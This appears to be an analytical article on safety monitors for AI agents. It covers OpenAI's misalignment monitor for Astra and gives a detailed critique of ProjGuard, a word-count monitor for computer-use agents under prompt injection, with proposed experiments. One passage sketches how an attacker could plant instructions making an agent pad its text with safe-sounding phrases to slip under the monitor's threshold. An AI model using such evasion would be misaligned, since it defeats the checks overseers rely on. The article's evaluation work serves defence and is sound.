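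OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced a misalignment monitor for customers' use of the model Astra. The monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop unauthorised activity. When it raises an alarm in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue. Through the API, where there may be no person watching, the task stops, so a false alarm disrupts an API customer's work more. OpenAI expects some false alarms on legitimate work, including long agent tasks that don't appear to involve cybersecurity. It removes the cyber safeguards for approved defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

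### The missing recall figures

Neither company gives its alarm thresholds or its recall on real traffic in these documents. Anthropic reports the share of harmful examples that the Opus 5 safeguards catch, but it compiled those examples itself. OpenAI doesn't report what share of activity its classifiers escalate, or how many of the alerts are correct. Thresholds could help attackers, which is an obvious reason to keep them secret but a weaker reason to withhold the alarms' precision.

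Recall on real traffic is also hard to measure. If the cascade with 85.5% recall handles 10,000 runs a day and 10 are unsafe, it misses about 1.5 of them. Reviewers would have to read nearly 7,000 unflagged runs to find one.

An operator can instead send a random 1% of the runs below the first threshold to the second stage. In the example, this raises the average cost from 0.051 to about 0.061 units per run. The probe misses one unsafe run a day, so the sample would include a miss only about every 100 days, too rarely to be much use. A service with a million runs a day would find about one a day, and after a few months it could estimate the probe's recall fairly well. The count would still leave out unsafe runs that both stages misjudge.

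## A published system examined: ProjGuard

ProjGuard is a monitor for computer-use agents under prompt injection. Contreras and colleagues published it in May 2026 and later revised the paper. It uses word counts, one direction, one threshold and one response to an alarm, which makes it close to the simplest complete system possible. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, it cut unsafe runs from 16% to 3% and raised completed tasks from 59% to 65%. These are good results for such a simple monitor, but the paper omits most of the tests that would show whether they hold outside its benchmarks.

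### From the agent's text to a new action

At every step, ProjGuard does the following:

1. It joins the agent's latest response to all its earlier responses in the run.
2. It hashes this text into a feature vector with 2,048 positions.
3. It projects the vector onto an LDA direction, which gives one number, z.
4. It compares z with c₀, the centre of the safe runs used for fitting, and c₁, the centre of the unsafe ones, and computes a risk score between 0 and 1.
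5. If the score is above 0.6, it calls a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to propose the agent's next action. Otherwise the agent carries on.

ProjGuard uses only the agent's responses and has no separate record of what the user requested. If an agent writes that it is drafting a resignation letter, ProjGuard gives the same score whether the user or an attacker asked for the letter.

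Scoring the whole history lets evidence from several steps add up, but it also makes z sensitive to the length of the history. Common hashing software scales every vector to the same length by default. With this scaling, a 100-word plan to resign that follows 2,000 words of ordinary work has only a small effect on z, because it makes up less than 5% of the text. Without scaling, the counts grow as the run goes on, and z can drift up or down just because the agent has written more.

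### One threshold with two settings

The risk score is

ρ = σ(α[|z − c₀| − |z − c₁|])

where σ is the logistic function and α sets how steeply the score rises. The bracket is the distance to the safe centre minus the distance to the unsafe one. Taking c₀ to be below c₁, there are three cases:

- If z is below c₀, the bracket is (c₀ − z) − (c₁ − z) = −(c₁ − c₀), whatever z is.
- If z is between the centres, the bracket is (z − c₀) − (c₁ − z) = 2(z − m), where m is the midpoint (c₀ + c₁)/2.
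- If z is above c₁, the bracket is (z − c₀) − (z − c₁) = c₁ − c₀, again whatever z is.

The bracket is therefore flat outside the two centres and rises in a straight line between them. With invented centres at −1 and 3 and α = 1, the scores are:

| z | Bracket | Risk score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | −4 | 0.02 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.98 |
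| 6 | 4 | 0.98 |

A run at z = 6 gets the same score as one at z = 3, so a reviewer can't use the score to rank the most suspicious runs. The alarms themselves are unaffected. Setting ρ equal to the threshold γ and solving for z shows that the alarm goes off when

z > m + ln(γ/(1 − γ))/(2α)

In the example, that is above 1.20. The centres also have to be far enough apart for the score to reach the threshold. With γ = 0.6 and α = 1, they must be more than 0.41 apart. If they were closer, the monitor would never raise an alarm. If the threshold were below 0.5, centres too close together could instead make the monitor raise an alarm at every step.

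ProjGuard's two distances and logistic function therefore amount to a single cut-off on a weighted sum of word counts. The parameters γ and α affect the alarms only by moving that cut-off. Contreras and colleagues varied them in separate experiments on OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for computer-use agents. The table lists all six settings in order of the cut-off's distance from the midpoint.

| γ | α | Cut-off relative to midpoint | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Calls to the corrective model |
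| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1 | −0.69 | 2% | 62% | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1 | −0.20 | 3% | 64% | 8 |
| 0.6 | 2 | +0.10 | 3% | 64% | 7 |
| 0.6 | 1 | +0.20 | 3% | 65% | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.41 | 4% | 65% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | +0.69 | 5% | 66% | 4 |

As the cut-off rises, the unsafe rate and completion never fall and the number of calls never rises, as expected if α and γ act as a single setting. The paper reports that α matters less than γ within the ranges tested. This follows from the formula, in which the tested values of γ move the cut-off by 1.39 in total and those of α by only 0.30. Raising α from 0.5 to 2 with γ at 0.6 has the same effect as lowering γ from 0.69 to 0.55 with α at 1, so a builder can fix α and tune only γ.

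### What the alarm contributes

Contreras and colleagues tested the alarm and the correction separately. The calls in the table are to the corrective model.

| Set-up, with GPT-5.2 as the agent | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 16% | 59% | – |
| Alarm without correction | 2% | 58% | – |
| Correction at every step | 2% | 66% | 708 |
| Correction after an alarm | 3% | 65% | 6 |

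An alarm that nobody acts on can't change what an agent does, so the 2% in the second row makes sense only if an alarm ends the run or if flagged runs no longer count as unsafe. In either case, the alarm caught about 14 of every 16 unsafe runs, a recall of 88%. The prompt-injection part of OS-Harm has 50 tasks, so in one pass the alarm would have caught seven of eight unsafe runs. That supports a recall above about 53% at 95% confidence.

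Completion fell by only one point in the second row. If an alarm ends the run, few false alarms can have interrupted runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The row doesn't show how many false alarms occurred in runs that would have failed anyway.

Calling the corrective model instead of ending the run raised the completion rate by seven points and the rate of unsafe runs by one point. An operator who cares mostly about safety could reasonably end the run and do without the corrective model.

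### The corrective model matters more than the threshold

Moving the threshold changed the unsafe rate by at most three points, while replacing the model that takes over after an alarm changed it by up to ten. Each cell below gives the unsafe rate, then the completion rate.

| Corrective model | GPT-5.2 as agent | Claude Opus 4.5 as agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16%, 59% | 12%, 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3%, 65% | 9%, 64% |
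| GPT-5.2 | 4%, 59% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11%, 61% | 2%, 68% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12%, 62% | not reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not reported | 10%, 63% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13%, 60% | 11%, 62% |

The abstract's 3% is the best of five results for GPT-5.2, and the median is 11%. All five use the same monitor, so the difference must come mainly from what happens after the alarm. With a small corrective model, the operator pays for the extra calls and still gets far more unsafe runs than if every alarm had ended the run.

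A more capable corrective model isn't always better. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected itself very well but corrected GPT-5.2 badly, while GPT-5.4 did well with GPT-5.2 but badly with Claude. The reason isn't clear from the results, so a builder has to test the pair of models they plan to use.

The two rows in which a model corrects itself are the most informative, because no stronger model steps in. The unsafe rate still falls from 16% to 4% for GPT-5.2 and from 12% to 2% for Claude, which is good evidence that interrupting the agent at a suspicious moment helps. Completion stays at 59% for GPT-5.2 and 68% for Claude. The six points of extra completion in the abstract therefore probably come from GPT-5.4 being better at the tasks, and adding a monitor alone is unlikely to raise completion.

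### The comparison with other monitors

In the main comparison on OS-Harm, Contreras and colleagues ran each method five times. The ± figures are standard deviations across those runs, in percentage points.

| Method | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrajAD | 20% ± 4 | 54% ± 5 | 28 |
| ShieldAgent | 16% ± 3 | 58% ± 4 | 16 |
| StepShield-style | 4% ± 2 | 64% ± 2 | 8 |
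| Jev | 3% ± 2 | 60% ± 3 | 20 |
| StepJudge-Safety | 2% ± 1 | 66% ± 1 | 708 |
| ProjGuard | 3% ± 2 | 65% ± 1 | 6 |

StepJudge-Safety asks a vision-language model at every step whether the response and action are safe. Its results, including the number of calls, are identical to those for correction at every step, so the two rows seem to describe the same experiment. ProjGuard nearly matches these results with far fewer calls, which is the paper's strongest practical claim.

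ProjGuard's lead over the other methods is less impressive. The StepShield-style monitor is within a point of it on both rates, which is less than the variation between runs. That monitor is also the researchers' own version of a published idea. The agent had more unsafe runs with TrajAD than with no monitor, and ShieldAgent made no difference, which suggests that these methods may not have suited the adapted test. The five repetitions also measure how much results vary on the same tasks, not how much the ranking would change with another 50 tasks.

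### The transfer test

The second benchmark is *RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which has 492 risky tasks on a virtual desktop. The danger comes from the environment in 254 of them and from the user's request in the rest. Contreras and colleagues took 25 of RiOSWorld's 50 tasks with pop-ups and 25 of its 50 tasks with text planted to mislead the agent. On these 50 tasks, ProjGuard cut GPT-5.2's unsafe rate from 18% to 4%, or from about nine tasks to two, and raised completion from 56% to 64%.

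The RiOSWorld result is better evidence than another test on OS-Harm would have been, because a different group designed the tasks. But it covers only two of the six environmental risks and leaves out the 32 tasks with phishing emails, which are the closest to the planted email in the resignation example. It also measures the whole system, including GPT-5.4. Correction at every step, with no alarm, reached 3% and 65% on the same tasks, so the transfer result could partly be due to a corrective model that works almost everywhere. To show that the direction transfers, the researchers would have to report how many unsafe and how many safe RiOSWorld runs raised an alarm.

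### How well the projection separates the runs

Contreras and colleagues chose hashing with LDA after comparing four ways of counting words or characters, each with four ways of reducing the counts to one number. They measured how well each combination separated the classes with two scores. The silhouette score is the average over all runs of (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a run's average distance to its own class and b is its average distance to the other class. The best possible score is 1. The Davies–Bouldin index is the sum of the two classes' average distances from their runs to the class centre, divided by the distance between the centres, so lower is better.

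| Method, after hashing into 2,048 positions | Silhouette | Davies–Bouldin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LDA | 0.953 | 0.524 |
| PCA | 0.928 | 0.531 |
| UMAP | 0.918 | 0.578 |
| t-SNE | 0.901 | 0.621 |

Researchers use UMAP and t-SNE, which are nonlinear methods, mostly to visualize data. Both methods took longer per run and separated the classes less well, so these results give no reason to use anything more complicated than a weighted sum.

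Surprisingly, PCA's axis separates the classes almost as well as LDA's, even though PCA doesn't use the labels and only 14 of the 196 runs in the paper's fitting set are unsafe. The largest source of variation in the agents' text must therefore be closely tied to the safe and unsafe labels. That variation could reflect a real change in behaviour or something as simple as the length of the text. A classifier that used only length would be a quick way to check.

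If LDA's silhouette score of 0.953 and Davies–Bouldin index of 0.524 both describe the 196 runs, the safe runs must be tightly clustered and the unsafe runs scattered. The 182 safe runs dominate the silhouette average, so they must lie, on average, within about 5% of the distance between the two centres. For the Davies–Bouldin index to reach 0.524, the 14 unsafe runs must then lie almost half that distance from their own centre on average. LDA assumes that both classes vary by the same amount. When the safe class is much tighter, a cut-off near the midpoint is probably too high, and a lower one could catch more unsafe runs with few extra false alarms. This is consistent with the threshold sweep, where the lowest threshold had the lowest unsafe rate, though it also reduced task completion.

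Neither measure tests detection. With ten times as many features as runs, data piling alone could give perfect values of 1 and 0, even with random labels. ProjGuard's figures fall short of those values, so the data aren't completely piled, but the figures don't measure how new runs would score. The first version of the paper, from May, gives the same separation figures and also describes 196 runs.

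### The cross-validated result

In a fairer test in the revised paper, Contreras and colleagues divided the 196 runs into five folds, fitted the direction on four and scored the fifth. With 2,048 positions, the AUROC was 0.998 and the F1 was 0.970. There are 182 × 14 = 2,548 pairs of one safe and one unsafe run, so an AUROC of 0.998 means that roughly five pairs were in the wrong order. With 14 unsafe runs, an F1 of 0.970 means that at most about one decision was wrong.

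This rules out the most serious concern, that the separation comes entirely from fitting noise. The AUROC also hardly depends on the number of positions. It was 0.997 with 512 positions and 0.994 with 8,192. Differences this small reflect only a few pairs, so a builder could use 512 positions instead of 2,048.

But the folds don't group runs by task, so runs of the same task can be in both the fitting and test data. All the runs come from 50 base tasks, about four runs per task, and the folds balance only the numbers of safe and unsafe runs. The direction could therefore do well on test runs only because they share file names and attack wording with the runs used to fit it.

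The result is also suspiciously good for so little data. Each fold leaves about 11 unsafe runs for fitting. The rough formula for fitting LDA with few unsafe examples implies that a direction with 2,048 features reaches an AUROC of 0.998 only if the classes lie about eight standard deviations apart along the best direction. The required separation may be smaller, because many features represent rare words and hardly matter. Even so, a gap of this kind suggests a very obvious difference in the text, which agents that quietly do the wrong thing seldom produce.

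One of the paper's plots supports this concern. It shows the same runs using Sentence-BERT, a neural network that converts text into a list of numbers meant to reflect its meaning. The two classes overlap more in this plot than they do with counts of words or short character sequences. If unsafe runs differed mainly in what the agent was trying to do, a representation of meaning should have separated the classes at least as well. The researchers write that surface wording contributes to the separation.

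### The threshold and the missing error rates

Contreras and colleagues chose the threshold on the same 196 runs they used to fit the direction, not on a separate calibration set, so the threshold may be too high or too low for new runs.

More importantly, the paper doesn't report a false alarm rate or recall on held-out runs. Its unsafe and completion rates depend on the alarm, the corrective model and the agent together. A poor alarm can still produce good rates, because a strong corrective model does little harm when called needlessly. The rates can also be bad despite an excellent alarm, as with GPT-5.4 mini.

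All the reported runs also took place under prompt injection, so the paper gives no figures for alarms on runs without an attack, which make up most ordinary traffic. It doesn't test an attacker who knows about the monitor either. Because z is a weighted sum of word counts, such an attacker could plant instructions for the agent to fill its responses with phrases typical of safe runs, which might lower the score enough to avoid an alarm.

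### Can six calls use 300 tokens?

ProjGuard's main selling point is its low overhead. The paper reports six calls, 300 tokens and 75 seconds, compared with 708 calls, 35,000 tokens and 90 seconds for a check at every step. These counts cover only the extra calls that the protection requires, so the unmonitored agent's count is zero.

Both rows work out at about 50 tokens per call, or fewer than 40 English words. That is enough for a model to name the next click and give a short reason. It is far too little for the input. A corrective model has to receive the state of the screen and some account of the task before it can propose anything, and other measurements on OSWorld, whose environment RiOSWorld also uses, show how much text that takes:

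- Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-Compressor*, shortened the text description of the screen to 22% of its original size. It still took up to about 3,500 tokens on average, depending on the application.
- Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, found that planning and reflection calls typically contain thousands of tokens, and that they grow because each prompt includes the history of earlier steps.
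- *OS-Symphony* (2026) reports about 270,000 tokens per task for its most expensive modules, 96% of them in the prompts.

The figure of 300 tokens is plausible only if it counts what the corrective model wrote in six calls and leaves out the prompts it read. If the ratio of prompt to answer tokens was the same as in *OS-Symphony*, the six calls would have used about 7,500 tokens in total.

ProjGuard still has an advantage over a check at every step, since the tokens per call are nearly the same in both rows. But the comparison with some other methods doesn't hold. Jev used 89,432 tokens for 20 calls, or about 4,500 per call, as one would expect if its count included the prompts. Comparing Jev's total with ProjGuard's 300 tokens makes the difference look about 90 times larger than the number of calls can explain.

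The spread across the five runs is odd too. ProjGuard's number of calls varies by ±3, which at 50 tokens per call should make its token count vary by about ±150, but the paper reports ±12. Jev's calls vary by ±5, which should make its token count vary by more than ±20,000, but the paper reports ±9.

It is also hard to find a unit for the calls that fits all the figures. If they are averages per task, a check at every step would mean 708 steps per task, whereas the agent in *CURA* made about 25 calls per task (9,100 over 361 tasks). If they are totals for 50 tasks, 708 is a reasonable 14 per task, but then six calls prevented six or seven unsafe runs. ProjGuard would have to be extraordinarily precise, with almost every call stopping a different attack, no false alarms and no second alarm in the same run.

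The times don't fit either interpretation. In the threshold sweep, going from four calls to ten added 12 seconds, or two seconds per call. Going from six calls to 708 added 15 seconds, or about a fiftieth of a second per call. Until the researchers publish the logs, a builder should rely only on the direction of the saving and measure its size on their own system. The saving in waiting time may be small, since by the paper's figures ProjGuard is only 17% faster than checking every step.

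### Experiments that would settle the doubts

Contreras and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps. They write that the monitor may need recalibrating in new environments, that their plots don't measure performance on held-out runs, and that new base tasks and paraphrased text remain to be tested. They also say that false positive rates and the timing of interventions are still needed to establish how early the monitor's warnings become useful. These are the right limits to state, and most of the experiments that address them need no new method:

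1. Fit the direction on 40 of the 50 base tasks, test it on the other ten, and rotate. Attack wordings should be kept apart in the same way. If the AUROC stays near 0.998, the concern about shared wording largely disappears.
2. Set the threshold on separate safe runs, then report the number of held-out safe and unsafe runs that raise an alarm, for OS-Harm and RiOSWorld separately. At an unsafe rate of 16%, collecting 59 unsafe runs takes about 370 attacked runs.
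3. Score the same runs using only the length of the text and the step number. ProjGuard's direction has to beat this clearly to be worth having.
4. Run the agent on ordinary tasks with no injection, including harmless ones about passwords, payments and resignations, and count the alarms.
5. Rewrite the attacks so that they keep their goals but share few words with the originals, and let some of them tell the agent which phrases to use.
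6. Call GPT-5.4 at randomly chosen steps, exactly as often as the alarm does. If the unsafe rate falls nearly as far, the credit belongs to the corrective model.
7. Publish input tokens, output tokens, calls and waiting time for each run, counted in the same way for every method.

The sixth experiment is the cheapest way to test whether the projection is responsible for ProjGuard's results. It needs so few calls per pass that repeating it several times on all 50 tasks would cost very little. A builder considering ProjGuard could start with this experiment and the length baseline before collecting any new attacks.
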